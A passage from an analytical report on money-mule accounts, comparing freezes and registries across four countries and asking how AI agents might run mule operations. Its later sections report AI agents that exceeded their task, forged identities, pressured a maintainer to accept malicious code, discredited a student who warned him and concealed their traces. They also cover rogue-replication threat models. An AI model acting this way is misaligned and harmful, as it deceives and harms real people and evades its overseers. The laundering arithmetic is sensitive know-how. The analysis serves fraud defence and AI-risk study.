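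A freeze on everything in one person's name also stops all her accounts at once, as in the strong form of the exposure view. On average, her extra accounts would then let her move money sooner, but not more of it in total.

### Blocking a known mule everywhere

Closing a mule's account doesn't stop the owner from opening another, so Thailand's central bank told banks to blacklist owners of mule accounts or make it harder for them to open new ones, according to The Nation's *Central bank closes some 200,000 mule accounts so far this year*. The Thai Bankers' Association developed a Central Fraud Registry that banks use to share the trail of suspicious transactions. About a month after it became fully operational, the registry had flagged more than 15,000 people who had opened accounts for illegal purposes, Fintech News Singapore reported.

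Since 31 January 2025, Thai banks have had to refuse transactions to or from suspected mule accounts. The Nation's *Bank of Thailand gets tougher on mule accounts with new rules* explains that banks can also refuse to open an account for a suspect. By May 2026, the authorities had 3.56 million mule accounts on record, sorted into colour-coded categories. According to Thairath, a government committee then agreed to share the data with currency exchanges, gold traders and non-bank financial firms, because launderers might use these businesses instead of banks.

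Draft criteria from 2026 would go further by having banks suspend mobile banking, cash machine and online transactions on all of an identified mule's accounts, at every bank, and bar the person from opening new ones, Thairath reports. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim complained. But the real-time database that would let all banks freeze a person's accounts at once was still a plan in September 2026, according to the government's account in Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026).

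It is unclear from these figures whether mule activity in Thailand fell. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection software, puts scam losses at more than 6 billion baht ($188 million) in the second quarter of 2025, after the January rules took effect. It also counts 3 million accounts suspended in the first half of the year. A longer list of mule accounts could mean that banks found more of the existing mules, or that criminals recruited more.

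Singapore restricts far fewer people. The Singapore Police Force's *Restricting Access To Facilities For Scam Mules* (2025) describes restrictions that began in October 2025. They can apply to anyone who has received a police warning or a conviction for a mule offence, and to suspects who seem likely to help scammers again while under investigation. These people can lose access to digital banking, card payments and cash machines, and the authorities can bar them from taking out new mobile phone lines. A later phase covers Singpass, the national digital identity, which people can use to open bank accounts.

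By 30 June 2026, the framework covered 1,423 money mules, 1,439 people who had supplied SIM cards, and 53 companies, according to Tabla's *New Anti-Scam Laws Target Carousell, TikTok Account Mules*. Banks and phone companies have mostly complied voluntarily or under rules for their own sector. A bill introduced in August 2026 would let the police order these companies to restrict services to a person for up to three years. The police could also order them to disable specific accounts for 30 days, renewable once for another 30 days. The police are developing a National Scams List that would automatically share suspects' identities, accounts and phone lines in real time, so that banks could act before the money moved.

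Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456.4 million in the first half of 2025 and S$913.1 million in the whole year, so losses in the second half were almost the same, at S$456.7 million. This is weak evidence for or against the framework, because it was in force for only the last three months of the year and losses depend on much besides mules.

### Shared lists in India and Britain

India's Suspect Registry began in September 2024. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, runs it with banks and other financial institutions. They share identifiers linked to suspects, as well as first-layer mule accounts, which receive money directly from victims. Banks use the registry to decline payments, freeze accounts and block risky new customers, according to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

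The registry has grown quickly. The figures in the table come from ministers' answers to parliament, as reported by ThePrint, News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) and Free Press Journal.

| Date | First-layer mule accounts | Suspect identifiers | Transactions declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early December 2025 | 2.47 million | 1.84 million | over Rs 80 billion |
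| End of January 2026 | over 2.7 million | over 2.3 million | Rs 95 billion |
| End of June 2026 | 3.21 million | 3.05 million | Rs 257 billion |

In the five months to June 2026, banks declined about Rs 162 billion in transactions, or Rs 32 billion a month, up from an earlier average of less than Rs 6 billion a month. The number of mule accounts on the registry grew by less than a fifth over the same period, so that growth alone doesn't explain the jump. More banks may have started checking the registry, or the government may have changed what it counts.

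The Rs 257 billion (about $2.7 billion) in declined transactions does not measure how much money victims were spared. A payer who tries the same transfer three times could add three declined transactions to the total, and a fraudster can give the victim a different account number after a refusal. Some of the declined payments may also have been legitimate.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, has also introduced MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning tool for detecting mule accounts. By 10 December 2025, 23 banks had adopted it, according to MediaNama (2025). The Reserve Bank refused to tell MediaNama how many accounts the tool had found, saying that disclosure could harm competitive interests, so the tool's effect is hard to judge. In May 2026, its developers agreed to use data from the Suspect Registry to improve it, according to The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts*.

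Britain's main shared list is the National Fraud Database, which the non-profit Cifas runs for nearly 800 members, who join voluntarily. To record someone as a mule, a bank needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal. It cannot use the database to warn others about a customer it only suspects.

Many confirmed cases never reach the National Fraud Database either. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) found that 25 firms had dropped 194,084 customers as money mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. One firm reported 6%, while others reported more than 66%. That left about 122,000 people whose next bank would find no record of the closure there.

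Firms were right not to report some of these cases, because the customer had been deceived or the evidence was too weak. The FCA examined a sample of unreported cases and thought nearly a third met the standard of proof. If the sample was typical, firms should have reported about 40,000 more people.

Banks were also slow to use the records they had. Of the 13 firms the FCA looked at closely, only one checked its existing customers against the database in real time. Most of the others missed new records that another firm had added, in one case for more than two years. A bank that checks the database only when someone applies for an account can refuse a known mule, but it won't notice when an existing customer loses an account elsewhere for acting as a mule.

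Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes some of the rise to better detection and a new reason for filing that Cifas introduced in 2025. Members may therefore be reporting a larger share of mules. At this rate, they would still record about 26,000 cases a year, far fewer than the 238,396 suspected mule accounts that British firms closed in 2025.

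### Making the mule's bank pay

Britain has also given banks a financial reason to find mules. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most fraud victims who were tricked into making a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. If a victim sends £4,000 to a mule, the mule's bank can now owe £2,000, a liability it didn't have before.

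Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of these scams on Britain's instant payment system was about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration.

The firms with the worst records improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. One firm told Frontier Economics that the rule was the main reason it invested in new detection models, closer monitoring of incoming money and a system for holding risky payments.

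This is the best evidence from the four countries that a measure reduced fraud, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the refund rule caused. Firms with very high fraud rates had the most room to improve, and some might have improved without it. Frontier Economics notes in its technical report that a law giving banks more time to hold suspicious payments took effect in the same month. The refund rule covered all banks at once, so there was no comparison group. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to notice the fraud, so the first-year figures miss many of those cases.

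Some of the fraud also seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Reported losses from payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase is more than half the £73 million fall, although scams are dated differently in the two figures. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing before the rule, and Frontier Economics had already included many of them when it calculated the 21% fall.

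Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters were asking victims for several smaller payments instead of one large one. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams.

Under the rule, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, so most of the refund money came from banks rather than mules. Firms also reported fewer new measures against onward transfers than against the first payment. The bank that receives the victim's payment has to share the cost of the refund, but this doesn't apply to the second mule's bank, which therefore has less reason to act.

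Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). Some of that money may be for older scams that victims reported late, but the total is still a reason not to assume that the first-year fall has lasted.

### New recruits, false names and foreign accounts

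A list of known mules cannot stop someone's first offence. In June 2026, Delhi police arrested ten people accused of promising work or money to unemployed people, who then opened bank accounts in their own names. The gang took the recruits' bank cards, chequebooks and registered phone numbers and supplied the accounts to fraudsters, according to Prokerala's *Mule account supply gang busted by Delhi Cyber Police, ten arrested* (2026). One recruit said he broke off contact when he learned what the account was for. Freezing everything else in his name would not have affected the gang, because it had no further use for him.

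Singapore's police report that nearly 15% of the people who let scammers use their phone lines in 2025 were repeat offenders. A perfect ban on known offenders would have left the other 85% or so free to take part. This is only a rough guide, since the share for bank accounts could be different and repeat offenders may each supply more lines or accounts. But a ban that starts after the first offence can't stop first-time mules, so it has to be combined with detection. A model like MuleHunter.AI can in principle flag a new mule by how she uses her account.

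New people also keep becoming mules, many of them young. Cifas reports that 57% of British mule cases in the first half of 2026 involved people under 30, and 17% involved people under 21. To limit how much money young recruits can move, Thailand's central bank planned daily caps of 3,000 to 10,000 baht (roughly $90 to $310) for people aged 12 to 18, including those with clean records.

If a criminal opens an account under an invented name, the mule register has no earlier record under that name. If he uses a stolen name, a freeze can affect the person whose name he stole. Cifas members recorded nearly 130,000 identity fraud cases in the first half of 2026, and Cifas warns of growing concern about synthetic identities and manipulated documents. Members also recorded nearly 40,000 cases in which a criminal took over an existing account, whose owner is a victim with a clean record.

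Bank employees can also undermine the checks. India's government told parliament in March 2026 that police had arrested eight employees in one case for allegedly finding mule accounts for criminals (TaxGuru, 2026).

National lists also don't apply in other countries. ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) reports BioCatch's claim that fraudsters who target Indians have moved from overseas mule accounts to Indian ones because of crackdowns on scam centres in South-East Asia. BioCatch has a commercial interest in the problem, and a scam centre can move without moving its accounts. If BioCatch is right, though, fraudsters used more Indian mule accounts while India's registry was growing, so the registry was not enough to keep them away.

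An operator who moves abroad still has to find new recruiters, and banks may look more closely at foreign transfers. In Britain, international scams rose by less than domestic ones fell, which suggests that fraudsters could not move everything abroad.

### Innocent people and the right to appeal

A mistaken freeze also does more harm when it follows the person. Someone with one frozen account can usually pay her rent from another, but not if every bank has frozen her accounts. The graph model in the previous section would flag about 4,900 honest accounts in every million. If banks automatically froze people based on these flags, each mistake could freeze all of a person's accounts.

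Mistaken account freezes caused a public dispute in Thailand in September 2025. Police and banks had extended their tracing to accounts that received transfers from mules, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). A trader who had sold goods to a mule could therefore find her own money frozen. The digital ministry insisted that banks were holding only the traced sum and that other transactions could continue, according to The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025).

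Errors made this worse. The Phuket News reported that police sometimes ordered a bank to freeze more than an account contained, and that some customers saw negative balances. In a separate fault on 1 September, some banks showed outdated balances, and the central bank told them to compensate affected customers. BioCatch says some merchants began to accept only cash, which would make their sales harder to trace.

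Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* reports that officials then reviewed more than 100 cases and unblocked only 11, because they found that most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money. An honest trader paid by a mule would also have a direct link, so this doesn't show that nine in ten of the owners were guilty.

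The authorities responded by speeding up corrections. Banks had to clear wrongful suspensions within a day, and often within three or four hours, according to MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025). They also promised to notify customers on the night of a suspension and to unblock innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint. Since March 2026, Thailand has had formal rules for removing people and companies from its published lists if they prove not to be involved, Thairath reports.

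In India, appeals have depended more on the individual bank and police force. *Durg’s cybercrime underbelly 3,162 accounts flagged, funds held still unquantified* (Singh, 2026) describes police records from one district. Police were still waiting for banks' information on 876 of the 3,162 flagged accounts. They had linked 1,668 others to criminal cases and dealt with the remaining 618 after examining them. Some of the 618 belonged to traders or to people who had themselves complained of fraud, and police cleared some holders who could document their transactions. Police could not say how many accounts banks had restricted, or how much money was in them.

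The Reserve Bank has now written a common procedure. Its September 2026 draft let banks hold a suspect sum immediately and gave customers 20 days to explain it (Business Standard, *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts*, 2026). Holds could last up to 60 days (Trivedi, *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts*, 2026). A hold that long could hurt a small trader who needs the money as working capital, even if she gets it all back. The Reserve Bank issued final rules in November after making some changes. They take effect in July 2027, though banks may adopt them sooner (EconoTimes, *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions*, 2026).

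In Singapore, the police notify people about restrictions and handle their appeals. They say they adjust restrictions to each person's risk and consider basic financial and communication needs. But people who appeal have to persuade the same organisation that classed them as a risk, possibly before any court has heard their case.

Britain puts more of the burden on the bank. A customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. In *DRN-5813514*, the ombudsman explains that a bank needs "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence for a Cifas record, and must remove the record if the customer was an unwitting mule. Monzo, the bank in that case, argued that the customer knew what he was doing, partly because he had opened the account only seven days before the money arrived.

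The process can still leave a mistake in place for years. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, Think Money, a financial firm, had wrongly recorded a man as a fraudster in 2022. It deleted the record after he complained in August 2025, and offered him £100, then £150. In the Ombudsman's *DRN-5763828*, another customer asked for his record to be removed after he found it hard to open accounts elsewhere. The investigator thought he had knowingly accepted fraudulent money, so the bank could keep a record on him.

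Britain's high standard of proof protects some of these people, but it also keeps banks from using the Cifas database to warn each other about a suspect while the money is still moving. Thailand's approach requires less certainty, so it can stop money sooner but depends on correcting mistakes within hours. A temporary hold on the traced sum, with prompt notice and a quick review, would preserve much of the speed with less harm to innocent people. A ban on using any bank calls for stronger evidence because it can last for years and a mistake is much harder to correct.

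## What would change if an AI ran the accounts

A gang could hand its mule accounts to an AI agent, a model that uses software tools and acts over many steps by itself. An agent could also run such accounts for its own purposes, with no person directing it. The delivery formula applies in both cases, but an AI operator can improve some of the formula's terms far more than others.

### The most that better management can add

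Suppose an AI agent takes over the hypothetical operator's 10 new accounts a day, uses each one up to its cap, loses nothing to freezes and pays nobody.

| Term | Human operator | Perfect management | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Throughput per account | $5,000 | $8,000 | 1.6 times |
| Share not frozen or reversed | 60% | 100% | 1.7 times |
| Share left after commission | 90% | 100% | 1.1 times |
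| Money delivered per day | $27,000 | $80,000 | 3.0 times |

Perfect management would only triple the money, and no real operator could get that far, because banks can hold incoming payments however quickly the operator reacts and people who lend their accounts want a fee. Gangs that hold a mule's card and phone number can already forward a payment within minutes, so speed adds less than one might expect. For an operator who wants $100 million in a week, perfect management would cut the number of four-day accounts from 11,600 to about 8,300.

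To gain more than that, an AI operator needs more accounts, accounts that last longer, or accounts with higher caps.

### Cheap attention and scarce people

Human gangs spend much of their effort on recruiting. Evil Corp gave new mules menial tasks for days or weeks, and somebody had to set the tasks and answer questions. An AI agent could do this for thousands of recruits at once. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a system whose maker reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour. Your Mule Cashout recruited 15,000 people and laundered at least $10 million. At a dollar an hour, having an agent spend ten hours on each recruit would cost $150,000.

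Persistence, which won over some of the Dutch mules, would also cost almost nothing.

But the number of willing people does not grow with the number of messages. Recruiters had already approached almost 10% of the young people in the Dutch survey. An AI that approached all of them would reach about ten times as many, and the share who agree would probably fall as banks and schools warned people about the messages. The recruiter also needs phone lines and social media accounts to send the messages. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI agents increase the speed and scale of fraud, but that unconvincing personas, delays in conversation and access to delivery infrastructure still limit it.

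Most gangs do not seem to lack criminal know-how. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models with requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft. Answers were graded on a six-point scale for usable material, and 88.5% fell in the bottom two levels, which cover refusals and generic information. Only 5.6% contained something ready to use. The figure was 22.5% for models whose safeguards had been removed, so the safeguards account for part of the low score. The test also covered written advice from models that newer ones have since overtaken. An agent that does the work itself could help a gang much more than one that explains it.

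An AI could save the operator attention more easily than time, because accounts would still need to build up a history. Banks can set lower limits for new customers, and a long, ordinary history makes a large payment less surprising. An article from ACAMS, a trade body for anti-money-laundering specialists, warns that AI agents can maintain fictitious people and businesses until they have a plausible transaction history. It gives no data, but the idea is reasonable, since tedium wouldn't stop an agent from keeping up routine transactions. But if each account needs six months of history, an operator who wants 32 new ones ready each day would have about 5,800 waiting at any time, and a bank could find and link them before they had earned anything. If recruited mules own the accounts, some will also change their minds during the wait.

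An AI could instead take over accounts that already have a history, and better hacking skills would help it do so. But their owners check their balances, so the AI may not be able to use the accounts for long.

### Whether an AI needs a bank

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered AI agents that no human controls. Such agents would earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR argued that the need for illicit income would not be a decisive barrier.

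Several later papers support the income side of this argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and that an uncontrolled AI could use the same methods. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI able to acquire cryptocurrency can, in effect, acquire any kind of resource, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

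An agent may not need much money either. At a dollar an hour, it costs $8,760 a year to run, about what an operator keeps from a single four-day account that passes on $3,000 a day. The supply of accounts matters only when there are many agents to pay for:

| Agents running all year | Cost per year | New four-day accounts per day | Accounts in use at once |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $8.8 million | 3 | 11 |
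| 100,000 | $876 million | 280 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | $8.8 billion | 2,800 | 11,000 |

A thousand agents could cover their running costs with as many accounts as one gang can find. A million agents would need new accounts at more than four times the rate at which British firms closed suspected mule accounts in 2025. The running cost of a dollar an hour is a maker's figure for one configuration, and an agent capable of running a fraud might cost several times as much. METR's argument therefore looks strong for a small population of agents, but for a very large one it depends on income that does not pass through mule accounts.

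The main reason to think that banking remains an obstacle, given by Qu and colleagues, is that an agent has no identity as a natural person. It would therefore struggle to use a bank and would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, agrees that a software agent cannot simply become a customer in regulated finance, because it would have to get through account opening, identity checks and money-laundering screening.

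How much this matters depends on the crime. A company that pays a false invoice sends the money to a bank account, and someone with a legal identity, real or stolen, has to hold that account. An agent that steals cryptocurrency, or persuades a victim to buy some and send it, can receive it without such an account.

An agent could also skip the step that gives human thieves the most trouble, changing cryptocurrency into cash. It mainly needs computing power and access to models. Qu and colleagues name services that already sell model access for cryptocurrency, so an agent could buy that access without cashing out.

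It would still depend on the companies that sell to it. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that pays its own way but runs on one host or through an account tied to an identity. Whoever closes that account stops the agent, however much money it has. To survive, it must start new copies faster than others shut the old ones down:

*rate of new copies > rate of takedowns*

A mule operator faces the same kind of race against banks, but an AI agent can copy software in minutes, whereas every recruited account requires another person.

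*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that a human criminal who uses an AI agent is no more anonymous and still has to disguise himself separately, because online services already tie customers to identities through accounts and authenticated payments.

Qu and colleagues answer that control by companies and governments affects how common self-funding agents are, not whether they exist. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks such agents are impossible, but the total that many accounts can move depends on how common the accounts are, so Qu and colleagues in effect concede that control matters here. They also found little evidence by April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long. Their examples include a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts, slightly more than the $168 a week it costs to run an agent at a dollar an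 hour.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that secretly ran on its developer's own machines would need no income to pay for hosting, so limits on bank accounts would not affect it.

### Forged documents and identity checks

An agent without a legal identity could try to borrow or invent one. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether AI models could invent one, along with other tasks an agent would have to complete to copy itself across the internet. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But every model failed a simple simulated identity check. In a summary of the work, AISI concluded that models would face significant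 barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the test.

AISI's later results don't settle whether models passed the identity check. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but the report gives no separate score for the identity check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still listed identity checks among the few areas where models fell short.

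All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models may be able to pass a simple check, especially since people have been selling forged documents for years.

In February 2026, Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge over the website OnlyFake. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called the case one of the first involving digital fake identity documents. SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake* reports that the site used AI and sold more than 10,000 documents. Prosecutors said customers mainly used them to get past identity checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges. The Washington Times (2026) adds that the site offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for 56 other countries, and brought in $1.2 million.

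That comes to less than $120 per document, while a working mule account can pass on thousands of dollars. If a forged image were all an operator needed, accounts would be almost as cheap as the images, and QQAAZZ's clients would not have paid up to half of their money to have it laundered. The case proves there was demand for the documents, but it doesn't show how many got past a bank's checks or how long the resulting accounts lasted.

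In November 2024, FinCEN warned US banks about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video and audio that imitate real people. FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* examined them in December 2025. According to a summary in *FATF Publications*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, deepfakes can defeat biometric checks, and AI can also produce paperwork that makes a false transaction look real. One defence FATF suggests, according to Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, is to confirm a customer's identity from independent sources. This can help catch even a realistic image of a fake passport, because an image generator can't add the passport to the issuing government's records.

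Figures from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, suggest that forgers are changing their methods more than they are growing in number. Digital Watch's *Deepfake and AI fraud surges despite stable identity-fraud rates* (2025) reports that Sumsub's measured rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while what the company calls "sophisticated" fraud rose by 180%. Sumsub defines that category itself and profits from concern about it, and it can't count the forgeries that passed its checks.

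Forged documents help least against checks that require a person to be present or that compare the customer with a record the forger cannot change. Where banks use such checks, an AI operator has to recruit someone with real documents, as human gangs do. It can do this online. Qu and colleagues mention a website where AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world.

### The fake identities of July 2026

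AI agents have already created false identities without anyone asking them to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network, but in 10 runs they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

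In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had warned the maintainer, and that the agent used a second account to discredit Demir. The agent also edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless, and considered starting again under a new name.

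These identities were accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub accounts are far easier to get than bank accounts. People can join for free without proving their legal name, and many honest programmers use a pseudonym. A new account can comment on a project straight away. A bank has to check who its customers are and can hold their money while it asks questions, but a comment has its effect once the maintainer reads it.

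The incident also gives the exposure view some support. AISI's security team first noticed the agent because it tried to conceal itself using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent also left accounts and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Reusing an account saves effort, but it connects runs that would otherwise have had nothing in common.

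AISI had created unusual conditions by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that the people were real. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give agents the tools to cause harm.

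Yet some of the agents went beyond their instructions when they could have solved the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety company Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests the problem will be hard to fix. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. An agent told to raise money might therefore try using false identities without being told to. Opening a bank account with a false identity would be much harder than any test these agents faced.

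### Whether copies of one model expose each other

Once an AI operator has its accounts, it has to keep banks from linking them. Using copies of one model for every account could make that harder, since copies with similar instructions may make similar choices, such as how they write to recruits or react to a refused payment. If a bank learned to recognise one such pattern, it could find every account that showed it, much as Anthropic linked accounts partly by the similarity of their requests.

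The copies may also need to communicate. According to Scientific American, OpenAI found that agents involved in a break-in at another company had used one of its internal systems as a message board for weeks, sharing login details and dividing up work. A shared channel gives investigators one place to look. But after OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the login details, the agents rebuilt the board another way.

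On the other hand, an AI can vary its behaviour more easily than people can. The case for SynchroTrap, Facebook's system for finding coordinated accounts, rested partly on how hard it is for attackers to spread their actions out. Much of that difficulty came from the attention people had to give the task, and an AI operator has plenty of attention to give. It could run each account at different hours and with different ordinary spending.

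Suppose that this works well. In the strong form of the exposure view, where detecting one account exposes all of them, the number of accounts that an operator can keep in use is

*accounts in use = √(new accounts per day ÷ daily risk per account)*

An AI could improve both numbers from the earlier example, which is the first row here:

| New accounts per day | Daily risk per account | Accounts in use |
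|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 32 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 316 |

An operator that recruited ten times as fast and ran a tenth of the risk would have ten times as many accounts in use. Either improvement alone would only triple the number. If detections exposed only part of the cluster, faster recruiting would help more.

Varying the accounts' behaviour also doesn't remove the links that the crime itself requires, such as the royalty payments that had to reach Michael Smith. An AI operator could divide its income among many destinations, but each would need its own account or wallet and its own way of turning the money into something useful.

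Lawful AI agents will make detection harder in a different way. AISI noted in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that people already trust agents to transfer valuable assets. An honest customer's agent might pay bills at four in the morning or make twenty small purchases in a minute. It might also make mistakes that look like fraud. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on 50 banking tasks, found that the agents sometimes made payments without matching approval.

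Automation therefore tells a bank less as more customers use agents. Take a million accounts, of which 1,000 are mule accounts and half of those run automatically. If one honest account in 1,000 is also automated, about a third of the automated accounts belong to mules. If one honest account in ten is automated, the share falls to 0.5%:

*500 / (500 + 99,900) ≈ 0.5%*

Banks can use AI as well. Gong cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of British financial firms already did, though few of their systems were fully autonomous. The extra capacity to review cases may help a bank more than it helps an operator, because banks are short of reviewers' time. OCBC's analysts, for example, can review only a tiny share of the cases that its model scores. An AI that competently did a first review of every case could find mules that nobody reviews today, and could call the sending bank while the money was still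 in the account.

The AI's judgements would need checking, because the agents in *Bank-World* often reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work, or found the right information and misused it. An AI reviewer with the same faults could quickly freeze the accounts of thousands of innocent customers. Better detection would not have stopped the withdrawals in Colombia, because TD Bank had already noticed them.

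A bank also has advantages that don't depend on who has the better model. It sees the payments in its own records, decides when they go through, and can change its checks without telling anyone. An AI operator learns about those checks mainly by losing accounts, so it has fewer chances to learn if accounts are scarce.

### Know your agent

If lawful agents identified themselves, an unidentified one would stand out again. Gong proposes "know your agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks for customers, with five parts:

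- Identity covers who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it.
- Capability is what the agent can technically do.
- Authority is what it may do, including its spending limits.
- Provenance is the record that connects each payment to an instruction.
- Recourse is the means of pausing the agent or disputing what it did.

Registration could greatly improve detection. In the example of a million accounts, suppose 99% of the honest customers with agents had registered them. About 1,000 honest accounts would then show unregistered automation, and roughly a third of the accounts showing it would again belong to mules. This assumes that criminals don't register their agents. But an operator who controls a mule's account could register an agent in the mule's name, and anyone checking the legal person behind it would find a real person with genuine papers.

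Registration can still help, because it lets the bank limit what each person sends. An agent's spending cap works like a per-account limit, and a customer can run several agents. If each had a cap of $2,000 a day, fifty agents could send $100,000 a day without anyone recruiting a mule. Banks would have to add up the payments of all agents that act for the same person, as the US cash rule requires for deposits.

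Most of the infrastructure does not exist yet. Gong reports research finding that many entries in one public agent registry were placeholders rather than active agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation from the US standards institute NIST, whose work was still at that stage in February 2026.

Another proposal, *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), tests whether a website's user is an AI agent. The website generates a set of facts, writes them up as a short report and asks a question about it. A language model can read the report and answer, while a simple automated program should fail. The test could help a website that wants to admit agents but keep out simpler bots. It cannot show how many agents are behind a group of accounts, because one model can answer for all of them. Similarly, Douceur's attacker used one computer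 to pass many tests.

### Proof of person

The issuer of a proof-of-person credential checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received one. The holder can then show the credential to a website without necessarily giving a name. An AI agent that copied itself a million times could not get a credential for each copy.

The benefit would be greatest where accounts are now easiest to open. If GitHub had required such a credential and allowed each holder one account, the agent in AISI's exercise could not have invented several supporters for its code. GitHub would also have had fewer contributors, since some people have no suitable documents and others would refuse.

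Banks already know their customers' legal names, so a credential would add less. It could let several banks recognise a shared customer without exchanging names, and apply one limit to all of that person's accounts. The Spanish group's 67 front men would then have had 67 limits instead of about 800. But the banks would have to cooperate, and they could achieve much the same with a shared customer register.

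Neither a credential nor a register shows who is giving the orders. The recruits in Delhi who handed over their bank cards could have handed over a credential too. Even if an issuer tied the credential to the holder's face or fingerprint, an operator could pay the holder to appear whenever a website required a check. Each check would take up the holder's time, so an operator with thousands of accounts would need thousands of people to be available when it wanted to move money. If a thief stole a credential or an issuer withdrew it by mistake, the owner might also lose access to every service that required it.

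Issuers would need their own checks to keep one person from enrolling twice. If they relied on images of documents, a forger could fool the issuer instead of the bank, then use that one credential to open accounts at every service that trusted it.
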